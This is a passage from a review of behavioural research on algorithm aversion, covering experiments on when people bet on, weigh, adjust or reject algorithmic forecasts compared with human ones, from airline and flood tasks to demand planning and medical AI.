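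People forgive machines less than humans for the same mistake, at least in written scenarios, but part of the reason seems to be that using a machine is the newer practice. If so, the reaction should fade in fields where algorithms have become routine. The experiments can't show which part of the description mattered, because they always combined long history, wide use and dependence. Participants also had no money at stake and made no forecasts themselves.

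Another possible reason is that people expect a person to improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report seven studies in which people avoided algorithms because they assumed that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Participants in the betting experiments also rated the human as better than the model at learning from mistakes, at 3.7 to 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant equally good and 5 meant the human was much better. Someone who believes this will expect the model to keep making similar errors and the person to make fewer. The belief was reasonable for a fixed statistical model, but it gave participants little reason to bet on themselves, since they had almost nothing to learn from without feedback during the ten paid forecasts.

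### The wish for a near-perfect answer

Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12.

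Someone who feels this way will accept a larger average error in exchange for a chance of being almost exactly right. For example, if felt error is the square root of actual error, a model that is always off by 20 has a felt error of √20 ≈ 4.47. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 50 the other half has an average felt error of (√0 + √50)/2 ≈ 3.54. This person would prefer the human, although the human's average error is 25 and the model's is 20. More generally, if felt error is actual error raised to some power, the person would prefer the human when the power is below about 0.76 and the model when it is higher.

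The same reasoning explains why people might reject even the best possible algorithm when the outcome depends heavily on luck. If the outcome is fully predictable, the best model is always right and nobody has a reason to avoid it. As luck plays a larger part, the model starts to make errors, and the first few points of error add the most to felt error. If felt error is the square root of actual error, going from an error of 0 to 5 adds 2.24, while going from 20 to 25 adds only 0.53. The same added luck therefore raises felt error less for a human forecaster who was often far off anyway.

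Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes some of the experiments. In one, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of a perfect forecast than to upgrade to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In another, people choosing between two models with the same average performance preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off. Dietvorst and Bharti also gave people tasks with different amounts of luck and let them choose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. The more luck was involved, the more often people chose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

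On this account, people prefer a forecaster that is sometimes nearly exact to one that is always moderately wrong, and have nothing against algorithms as such. They show the same preference in experiments where they choose between two models, and it should also lead them to choose an erratic algorithm over a steady human. The preference makes sense when a forecast is useless unless it is nearly exact. But for a manager who forecasts demand every quarter, the cost usually grows with the size of the error, and choosing a method for its occasional perfect forecasts means holding the wrong stock more often.

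The 2015 data fit this explanation badly. In the larger airline experiment, participants in every group thought the model more likely than themselves to produce a perfect forecast. Even among people who thought so, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. In the experiment with 206 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether the payment rule mattered. Some participants earned a dollar for each estimate within five percentiles, which rewards near-perfect answers, and others earned more for a smaller average error. The two groups bet on the model about equally often. A third group earned a dollar for each estimate within 20 percentiles and bet on the model less, apparently because the easier target raised their confidence in themselves. The wish for a perfect answer may therefore better explain why people keep to their own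 judgment in unpredictable fields than why seeing a model err puts them off.

Another Chicago Booth article describes an experiment in which people stuck with human forecasts when told that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, even though they believed it would do better than they would. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. This may explain why participants in the first betting experiment who saw both records and rated the model slightly above themselves still bet on themselves. On this reading, they had seen that the model was not good enough but did not hold themselves to the same standard.

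### Whether the weight on advice recovers

A single bet after a practice stage can't show how people respond when an algorithm makes a bad mistake and then does well. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 participants in the United Kingdom through ten rounds as managers of a flood protection organisation. In each round, participants looked at a chart of a river's past levels, forecast its next turning point, saw advice, and gave a final forecast that set the height of a sandbag dam. Every centimetre of error, too high or too low, cost them tokens worth real money. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, but the numbers were the same. The first round's advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

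The algorithm did not lose more influence than the expert after the bad forecast, contrary to what Leffrang and colleagues expected. Between the first round and the second, the change in the weight participants put on advice differed between the groups by 0.007, or by −0.08 after adjusting for their initial expectations. People came back to the algorithm once it did well, and they did so more than with the expert. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's, or by 0.32 with the same adjustment. The average weight over the whole experiment was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.

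With about 40 people in each group, these numbers are rough. The standard error of the first comparison is about 0.13, so the algorithm could have lost up to a quarter of a point more or less than the expert. The interval for the later rise runs from almost nothing to about 0.6. Leffrang and colleagues also calculated the weight from absolute distances, so a participant who moved away from the advice counts as having moved towards it, and some people may well move away after a terrible forecast.

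The design also made recovery easier. Each forecast came with its source's average error over the previous 34 periods, which helped participants see the bad one as an exception. The mistake came first, before anyone relied on the source, and nobody had started with higher expectations of the algorithm than of the expert. If high expectations make an algorithm's errors more damaging, as the airline experiment suggests, these participants had less reason to be disappointed.

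One explanation for the recovery is that recent events come to mind more easily, so nine good forecasts outweigh an earlier bad one. Another is that participants got better at judging the limits of their own abilities. According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, this happens when people work on a series of similar paid tasks with regular feedback. In the flood experiment, participants were told in every round how far off their own forecast had been.

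### Why choosing and weighing give different answers

The flood results seem to contradict the betting results, but the experiments differ in both task and measure. The students task is cue-based, meaning people forecast from several facts about each case. The flood task is a time series, so they forecast the next value from earlier ones. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, observed that the wider literature divides in the same way. In cue-based tasks, people preferred algorithmic forecasts before they received feedback on outcomes, and human forecasts afterwards. Researchers had found the opposite in time series tasks.

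The cue-based and time series studies got different results because they used different measures, not because people forgive algorithms more easily in one kind of task. The cue-based studies asked people to choose a forecaster, while the time series studies measured how far people moved towards advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked people to choose a forecaster in a time series task, feedback had the same effect as in the cue-based studies. In a second experiment, guidance on how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effect of feedback.

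This is probably partly because an all-or-nothing choice exaggerates small changes of mind. If feedback lowers the weight someone would like to give the algorithm from 0.55 to 0.45, their choice can flip while the weight on advice barely changes. An all-or-nothing choice also prevents people from correcting the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same team as the betting experiments, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

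This explains why the effects differ in size, but not why they would point in opposite directions. Feedback may show people the algorithm's mistakes, which makes it less attractive as a sole forecaster, and their own mistakes, which makes any advice more useful. They could then give the algorithm more weight in each forecast and still refuse to let it make all the forecasts alone.

Which measure matters depends on the decision. A hospital that buys or cancels a prediction tool is choosing whether to use it at all, and one widely reported error could end the contract. A person who checks a weather forecast before planning a picnic is deciding how much weight to give it, and will probably keep using the forecast after it fails to predict rain.

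### Mistakes by AI systems

The experiments on how people react to seeing algorithms err have mostly used statistical models, and participants learned the correct answer seconds after each forecast. Someone who asks a chatbot whether interest rates will rise next year has to wait a year to find out, and may have forgotten the chatbot's forecast by then. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms that rarely err or whose errors they don't see. They cited the enthusiastic press coverage of Nate Silver's election model, which called all 50 states correctly in 2012, and doubted that this enthusiasm would extend to algorithms people had seen fail.

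Users who do catch a chatbot's mistakes may also react less strongly than the participants in 2015. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning system more capable of near-perfect forecasts than a fixed formula with the same record, because the system can improve, though he had not tested this. Results from Tariq and colleagues also suggest that people become more lenient towards algorithms as these become the normal way to do a job. However, they tested fictional admissions software, and people may react differently to a chatbot that explains or apologises for an error.

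AI systems have also begun to choose between forecasters, for instance when an assistant consults several sources for its user. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) adapts the betting design to test language models instead of people. Because the models were trained on human text, they might be expected to share the human aversion to algorithms, but as the title indicates, their biases were inconsistent.

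In all five betting experiments the model was the better forecaster, so abandoning it was a mistake. When a system is unreliable, losing confidence in it after an error is the right response, but people do not always do so. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which nearly 80% of participants wrongly agreed with a flawed computer system for criminal law. In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier criticize forecasting research for concentrating on getting people to use algorithmic advice more and largely ignoring the risk that the advice is bad.

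## People's own judgment, expertise and control over the forecast

In four of the five betting experiments, participants chose between the statistical model's forecasts and their own, so some of their apparent aversion to algorithms may be ordinary overconfidence.

### The model against oneself and against a stranger

Logg and colleagues tested this by changing only whose estimate participants could choose instead of the model's. They used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and recruited 403 participants. Everyone read that experienced analysts had built the model and that participants would have all the information it used. Before seeing any facts about the state, 197 participants chose whether the model's estimate or their own would determine their bonus. The other 206 chose between the model's estimate and another participant's.

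Of the participants choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. This may be because participants had more confidence in their own estimates (rated 2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53). Their confidence in the model was about the same whether the alternative was a stranger (3.80) or themselves (3.72).

Even so, two thirds of people preferred the model's judgment to their own, so appreciation shrank but did not turn into aversion. The third who relied on their own judgment probably did worse as a result, since the model is about twice as accurate as people at this task. Some of them may have known this. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people followed their intuition while admitting another judgment was more likely to be right.

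### Whether a preference for humans differs from aversion to algorithms

People sometimes prefer to rely on a human even when it leaves them worse off. In *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, Morewedge (2022) attributes this to biased evaluations of oneself and other people, rather than to the general aversion to algorithms that many researchers see. On this account, the preference should appear more narrowly, where a person's identity is under threat, as when a wine critic has to defer to a chemical test, and where there are no clear criteria for a good answer.

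Choices alone can't show whether people overrate human forecasters or underrate algorithms, because the two errors lead to the same choice when they are the same size. Telling them apart requires separate ratings of each forecaster and a record of how accurate each one was. The first betting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues has both. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes still overrated it, but they overrated themselves by more, which fits Morewedge's account.

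Other results from the same experiment fit less well with the idea that overconfidence is the main reason people avoid the model. Seeing the model err lowered people's opinion of it far more than their opinion of themselves, so they changed their minds mainly because they thought less of the model. Seeing their own poor results did not make people more willing to bet on the model, as it should have if overconfidence were the main obstacle.

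If people overrate other humans, they seem to do so mainly for those with some standing, such as experts. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, and in the first one by Hou and Jung, participants gave an ordinary stranger less credit than an algorithm.

Newer work is evidence against a general aversion to algorithms, but it doesn't settle whether the bias lies where Morewedge puts it. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings split about equally. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it and many did not move at all. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024) found an overall preference for human decision-makers, but it came mostly from participants who believed that humans perform better in the real world. Participants who believed the reverse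 tended to prefer the algorithm. Antoniou found no systematic preference for human answers. These results suggest that preferences depend largely on beliefs about performance. Whether those beliefs overrate humans or underrate algorithms depends on which actually performs better, and that varies by task.

### National security professionals

People who forecast for a living have better reason to trust their own judgment, and their identity is more tied to it. In their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in national security, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then gave probabilities for three events: sanctions over a cyberattack, Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and the United Kingdom formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017.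 They then saw advice and answered again. The advice on the three events came from an online forecasting tournament and was labeled as coming from either an algorithm or the tournament's forecasters.

The professionals moved much less towards the advice than the online workers (d = 0.60), and on average covered less than the usual 30% of the distance to it. The online workers gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic than to advice labelled as human, while the professionals discounted both heavily. Logg and colleagues connect this with an earlier study in which practising attorneys gave less weight than law students to a second opinion about a jury's verdict.

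Giving advice a low weight can be right for someone who knows more than the adviser. By the formula for the best weight, moving 30% of the way toward the advice suits a person whose typical error is about two thirds of the adviser's. The professionals' scores showed no sign of such an advantage. They were about as accurate as the online workers when the advice was labelled as human, and less accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic.

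That difference in accuracy is fragile, though, because it rests on only three events. The tournament's forecasts were 20% for Tesla, which fell 3,770 cars short, and 54% for Brexit, which went ahead on time. Their Brier scores were 0.08 and 0.42. The sanctions forecast scored 1.55 because the sanctions came just before the deadline, and this raised the average to 0.68, worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% to everything. A participant who began at 50% on all three questions would have become less accurate by moving towards the advice, so the online workers can have gained from it only because some of their first answers were further off. If the sanctions had come a few days later, the advice would have averaged 0.18, and ignoring it would have looked like a much worse choice. The accuracy result was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

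The experiment also can't show that expertise caused the discounting, because the professionals differed from the online workers in other ways. They were older (46 against 39 on average), nearly all men, and competing for an iPad instead of $10. Some of them may have made few forecasts, since the group's average rating of how often they forecast at work was 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The professionals probably took less advice of any kind. They did not distrust algorithms in particular, since they treated tournament forecasters the same way.

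### Overrides at work

Companies that sell physical goods keep records that help answer the same question. Software forecasts demand for each product, a planner may change the forecast, and sales later show whether the change helped. A planner defers to the algorithm by leaving its forecast unchanged.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large. Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, although such information is the usual reason for letting them intervene. Planners seemed to respond to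 cues that were irrelevant or uninformative.

An older analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), shows a similar pattern in more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help more, and small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners may make large changes when they know of something specific, such as a cancelled order, and small ones when the number just looks a little off. Optimism could also explain why lowering a forecast helped more than raising one, because an optimist needs a good reason to cut a forecast but little reason to raise one.

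Fildes and Goodwin list several reasons for overriding a forecast, including optimism, information from sales and marketing, and a large error in the previous forecast. The last reason matches the betting experiments, where people became less willing to bet on a model after seeing it make errors. A planner who adjusts the forecast after every large error will often be reacting to random variation.

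These records are better evidence of what professionals do than laboratory tasks are, but they can't show whether planners resist algorithms in particular, because nobody gave the planners the same starting forecast under a colleague's name. Planners may also override forecasts because they see changing the numbers as their job.

### Someone to blame

Someone who forecasts for an employer may also care about who will be held responsible for a mistake. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all of whom had a budget and at least one subordinate. Each manager played the head of a business unit that made walking frames and had to forecast its sales for the next year. Either a human marketing expert or an AI recommended a figure, which the manager could change. The further the forecast was from actual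 sales, in either direction, the lower the unit's profit and the manager's pay, which could range from €1.25 to €1.92.

Aschauer and colleagues deliberately made the advice bad by calculating it with exponential smoothing, which sets each year's forecast to a weighted average of the previous year's sales and the previous year's forecast. Because this method uses only past data, it is unsuitable for sales that keep growing, and these grew by about 5% a year. Managers could see five years of past forecasts and sales, so they could have noticed the problem.

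The management board would question the competence of anyone whose forecast was off by more than 10% and demand a written justification. Some of the managers, however, learned that they would be excused from justifying themselves, however large the error, if they left the recommended figure unchanged. For them, the adviser could take the blame. The table shows how far managers moved from the bad recommendation and how wrong their final forecasts were:

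| Adviser | Could the adviser take the blame? | Average change to the advice | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Marketing expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 5.99% | 16.97% |

When nobody else could take the blame, managers treated the expert and the AI alike. When the human expert could take the blame, they changed the bad advice about half as much and made slightly larger errors. Letting the AI take the blame had no such effect. Managers rated the two advisers as equally competent and trusted them equally, so the difference in this experiment seems to come from something other than expected accuracy. In a comparison of human and algorithmic advice at work, people could therefore appear averse to algorithms when they really want someone else to take the blame.

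Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. But in their study, the rule excused managers who followed the AI as fully as those who followed the expert, and in both cases managers reported feeling less responsible when the adviser could take the blame. It is therefore odd that they did not rely on the AI. Managers who felt comfortable dealing with the AI changed its advice less than those who did not (4.48% against 6.85%), which Aschauer and colleagues take as a sign that a more sociable machine makes a better scapegoat.

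The statistics are weak for conclusions this specific. The p-values were 0.059 for the difference between the expert and the AI in how much blame mattered, 0.071 for the effect of the AI's sociability, and 0.09 on a one-sided test for the rise in error with the blamable expert. The experiment began with 225 managers and kept only those who answered every comprehension question correctly. That left 87 managers whose adviser could not take the blame and 56 whose adviser could. The second group may be smaller because its rules were harder to follow. Writing 200 characters is also a mild penalty, as Aschauer and colleagues concede, and some managers may have wanted only to avoid the chore.

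Accountability can also increase deference to software. Aschauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which forecasters who had to explain their changes in writing made fewer and smaller ones. Employers who demand reasons for every override will get more deference to the software, whether or not its forecasts warrant it.

### A small say in the result

Managers who can't change a forecast still have to live with it, and many people would rather not use a forecast on those terms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested what happens when people can change it a little, in four experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted either how high school students had done on a maths test, in percentiles, or how states ranked for airline passengers. They knew the model's average error, 17.5 percentiles or 4.3 ranks, and chose between relying on the model and making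 all 20 forecasts themselves without seeing the model's. The experimenters varied how much someone who chose the model could alter its forecasts:

| Experiment | Allowed change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test, 288 people in a laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| | Any amount, on 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Airline ranks, 1,040 people online | None | 47% |
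| | Up to 5 ranks on each | 75% |
| | Any amount, on 10 of the 20 | 77% |
| Maths test, 816 people online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

In the last row, people could change the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, which can do very little about an average error of 17.5, even if every change is in the right direction. Yet offering this option raised the share who chose the model by 21 points, nearly as much as allowing changes of up to 10 percentiles. On average, people did not use the full adjustment they were allowed. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5.0, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3.

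So people seem to value having some say, almost regardless of how much difference it can make. But the procedure may have strengthened the effect. Participants who could not change the model's estimates had to type a statement saying so, to show they understood the rules. They then chose whether to use "only" the model's estimates, while others could use them with adjustments "if need be". Some people may have turned the model down because the instructions had just drawn their attention to what they would be giving up.

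People also reacted less strongly to errors when they had some control over the forecast. In the fourth experiment, 818 people worked through ten forecasts. Some had to accept the model's figures, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. All of them then learned their average error. Only those who had to accept the figures became clearly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, although their forecasts were, if anything, slightly more accurate. When participants chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the figures picked the unaltered model, compared with 12% of those who had not. The people without control had made no forecasts themselves, so they may also have learned less about how hard the task was.

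In that second round, people who picked limited adjustment had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as people who picked the unaltered model (18.2). People who adjusted freely were off by 20.3 and people who relied on themselves by 24.5. Because people chose their own methods, careless forecasters may have been more likely to pick the less accurate ones, but the ranking is plausible. Limited adjustment reduces accuracy only slightly and keeps people from abandoning the model.

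In the airline experiment, letting people overrule the model completely on half of the forecasts led as many people to choose the model as a five-rank limit on changes did. But their forecasts were no more accurate than those of the group that couldn't make changes, because they made larger changes. In the company records, by contrast, large changes helped and small ones hurt. The results differ because participants in the experiments had the same information as the model, so their large changes were mostly noise, whereas a demand planner sometimes hears about a promotion or a lost customer that isn't in the software's data. A tight limit on changes would prevent planners from using this extra knowledge, which is the reason to employ them.

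Control over the forecast matters less when people choose between an algorithm's judgment and another person's. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) told participants that a human's recommendations and an algorithm's were equally accurate on average, and participants preferred the algorithm's in 66% of choices. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points, much less than in the 2018 experiments. It also lowered accuracy.

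### Seeing how the model works

Participants in the 2018 experiments knew almost nothing about how the model reached its forecasts. If people want control because they can't see the model's reasoning, showing it to them might make control unnecessary. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour.

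They used a model that people can inspect. It starts from a baseline and adds a separate amount for each fact:

predicted rentals = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(wind speed) + f₃(humidity) + f₄(time of day) + f₅(type of day) + f₆(weather)

Each function f can be drawn as a graph that shows how many rentals the model adds for a warm day or subtracts for a night-time hour. The forecast is the sum of these amounts. Bohlen and colleagues included the graphs in half of the conditions. Both with and without the graphs, they varied whether participants could change the forecasts not at all, by up to 50 bicycles, or as much as they liked. All participants learned that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average, in a scheme that rented out an average of 190 an hour.

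Control had nearly the same effect as in 2018. When people could not change the forecasts, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% when they could change them by up to 50. Seeing the reasoning in the graphs made little difference, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them and 60.2% without them. The effect of control also did not seem to depend on whether people saw the graphs.

Average errors followed a similar pattern:

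| Control over the model's forecasts | Error with graphs | Error without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Complete | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the graphs did a little better at every level of control, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Even participants with complete freedom to use the model had a higher average error than the model's 80. Most participants would have done better to copy it, but 68 of the 280 beat it, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

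The study had too few participants to rule out an effect of transparency. The difference in model choice was 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 11 points in the opposite direction to 18 in the expected one. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect on accuracy of the size they observed would take 1,289 participants. Their graphs were also a weak form of explanation, because participants saw them only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs described the model in general without explaining any particular forecast. Earlier results on interpretable models are mixed. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people became less averse to an algorithm when they could follow its reasoning, and a 2021 study in which people were no more likely to follow a simple, visible model than an opaque one.

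An AI assistant can explain a single forecast in words and answer questions about it, which is closer to how a human adviser works than a set of graphs. But an explanation may not add much. In the 2025 work on moral judgments and ChatGPT, the advice influenced people with or without a justification. Logg and colleagues also thought that some information about how an algorithm works might put people off, particularly those uncomfortable with numbers.

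### How well interventions work on average

Experimenters have tried many remedies for algorithm aversion, including adjustment and transparency. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on such interventions. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, so a random person who received an intervention would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who did not about 56 times in 100. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 65 times in 100.

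Converting Bohlen and colleagues' percentages through odds ratios puts their results on roughly the same scale. Being able to adjust the forecasts has an effect of about 0.55, and seeing the graphs about 0.09. The same conversion gives about 0.48 for the two-percentile adjustment of 2018. A small amount of control is therefore among the stronger remedies, and showing the model's workings, at least as graphs, is among the weaker ones.

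Capogrosso and colleagues identify two other promising approaches: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither makes the algorithm more accurate, so both would presumably also draw people towards a bad algorithm, and an experiment that counts every increase in use as a success can't detect that harm. The second approach relies on the idea that some questions suit calculation better than others, so people may be more willing to use the same forecast when the question sounds like a matter of measurement rather than taste.

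## Which questions people hand to algorithms

### Questions that sound objective

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) tested whether people rely on algorithms more for objective tasks, where the answer depends on measurable facts, than for subjective ones, where it depends on opinion or intuition. Across four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000, people trusted and relied on algorithms less when the task seemed subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the same researchers explain that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

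How objective a task seems can depend on how it is described. According to Boston University's summary of the research, people clicked more often on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it presented choosing a partner as a matter for quantifiable data. Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed to deal with emotions more as humans do.

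Clicking on an advertisement shows interest in a service, but it doesn't require people to weigh a forecast against their own view. People who do have to weigh one may care less about how subjective the question is. When Logg and colleagues asked participants to predict romantic attraction, a highly subjective question, they still moved further towards advice labelled as an algorithm's than towards advice labelled as coming from people.

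### Hard questions

An objective question can still be hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three judge-advisor experiments with a total of about 1,500 participants, who guessed how many people were in a photograph. They received advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. The advice was correct except in the third experiment, where half of it was double the true number.

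On hard pictures, participants in the first experiment put about 0.13 more weight on the crowd's advice than they did on easy ones. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the crowd's on both kinds of picture, and the gap was larger on hard ones. Adding up the published regression coefficients gives these gaps:

| Experiment | Extra weight on the algorithm, easy pictures | Hard pictures |
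|---|---|---|
| 1: each person saw one source, correct advice | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 2: each person saw both sources, correct advice | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 3: correct advice | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 3: advice twice the true number | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The difference between easy and hard pictures was small but consistent, at 0.035 to 0.038 in all three experiments. Someone whose first guess was 100 people away from the advice would move about 13 people closer because the picture was hard, and fewer than 4 more because the advice also came from an algorithm.

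It makes sense to move further toward advice on hard pictures, because people should rely more on advice when their own errors are larger. Giving the algorithm's advice extra weight on those pictures makes sense only if difficulty reduces its accuracy less than it reduces the accuracy of the average of 5,000 people. Participants may well have believed that, but the experiments gave them no evidence for it.

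In the third experiment, participants judging easy pictures gave the crowd's advice about 0.11 less weight when it was wrong, and the algorithm's advice more than 0.14 less. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise algorithms more for bad advice. Even so, wrong advice from the algorithm still influenced participants more than the same wrong advice from the crowd. On hard pictures, judging by the coefficients, participants seem to have given wrong advice about as much weight as correct advice, presumably because they could not tell that it was wrong.

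Earlier research on difficulty conflicts with these results. Bogert and colleagues cite one paper in which difficulty had no effect on algorithm appreciation and another in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. But tasks can be hard for different reasons. A crowded photograph has a definite number of people in it, and good software could count them. Next year's election result is hard to forecast partly because it depends on events that have not happened. In the experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti, people kept to their own predictions more often as luck played a larger part. So people may rely on algorithms more when a question exceeds their own skill and less when nobody can know the answer.

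### Serious consequences

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less likely to choose the more accurate forecaster when they had more to lose, even though they had more reason to. In the study, 143 students in Germany played a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or human specialists would carry out a service. Each student considered one of six services: driving passengers, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files, matchmaking, choosing recipes for cooking boxes, or drawing up weather forecasts.

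All the students learned that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%. They drew a card that won them €4 with a probability of 70% if they had chosen the algorithm and 60% if they had chosen the humans. Choosing the humans therefore cost 40 cents on average, whatever the service, but 39% of the students still did so. For driving, scans and case files, 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% for matchmaking, recipes and weather forecasts.

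The six services also differ in how common automation is. Computers already produce weather forecasts, for example, while few of the students would have ridden in a driverless car in 2020. When Filiz and colleagues grouped the services by how common automation was, they found a difference almost as reliable as when they grouped them by seriousness (p = 0.056, against 0.014). The students' ratings of seriousness were also a little odd. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave recipes 7.9, not far below criminal case files at 8.7, and weather forecasts 5.5.

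In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) varied only the stakes. They asked 150 students to choose between a management consultant with a 60% success rate and a computer program with a 70% success rate for a company decision. Half read that failure would reduce profits minimally, and half read that it could threaten the company's existence. In the first group, 17% chose the consultant, compared with 31% in the second (p = 0.056).

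Filiz and colleagues found a sharper contrast among the 99 business students, with 12% choosing the consultant when little was at stake and 36% when the company might collapse. The researchers suggest that these students were more familiar with such decisions. But their figures imply that the other 51 students leaned the opposite way, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant in the low-stakes case and 6 of 28 in the high-stakes case. These groups are too small to show a real reversal, but the overall result depends entirely on the business students.

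Students earned €1 for success in both versions, so the more serious version had higher stakes only in its story. If the effect is real, it may be because people want to hold someone responsible for a disaster, as the managers studied by Aschauer and colleagues seemed to. Filiz and colleagues did not measure responsibility, so their experiments can't test this.

### People who think their case is unusual

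A statistical forecast for one person is based on what happened to other people, so a patient who hears that 70% of similar patients recover may wonder how similar those patients were. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "uniqueness neglect" for people's fear that a machine will overlook what is special about their case.

The Association for Psychological Science's *I, Psychologist* summarises research with more than 2,500 participants. People were less likely to schedule a diagnostic exam, and less willing to pay for it, when a machine rather than a human would perform it, even when they read that the two were equally accurate. Those who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI as offering personalised care or as supporting a human doctor. People's choices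 changed when the researchers changed their beliefs about personal treatment, which is better evidence that those beliefs explain the resistance than a correlation would be.

Three of the studies, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, included cases where the AI was more accurate than the human. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that participants on average preferred the AI in all of these cases, with mean ratings of 4.6 to 5.3 when it was slightly better and 5.5 to 6.0 when it was much better.

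Longoni and colleagues (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never said patients always refuse AI. They argue that patients treat automation as a drawback and weigh it against accuracy and price. As evidence, they report that a more accurate AI attracted people less strongly than a human with the same advantage in accuracy.

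In another study, people chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price. On average, they disliked automation about as much as they valued accuracy over this narrow range (−29.8 versus 26.5). The value people placed on automation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52. If these values followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of people would have preferred the machine at equal accuracy and price.

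### Two dimensions that might explain the pattern

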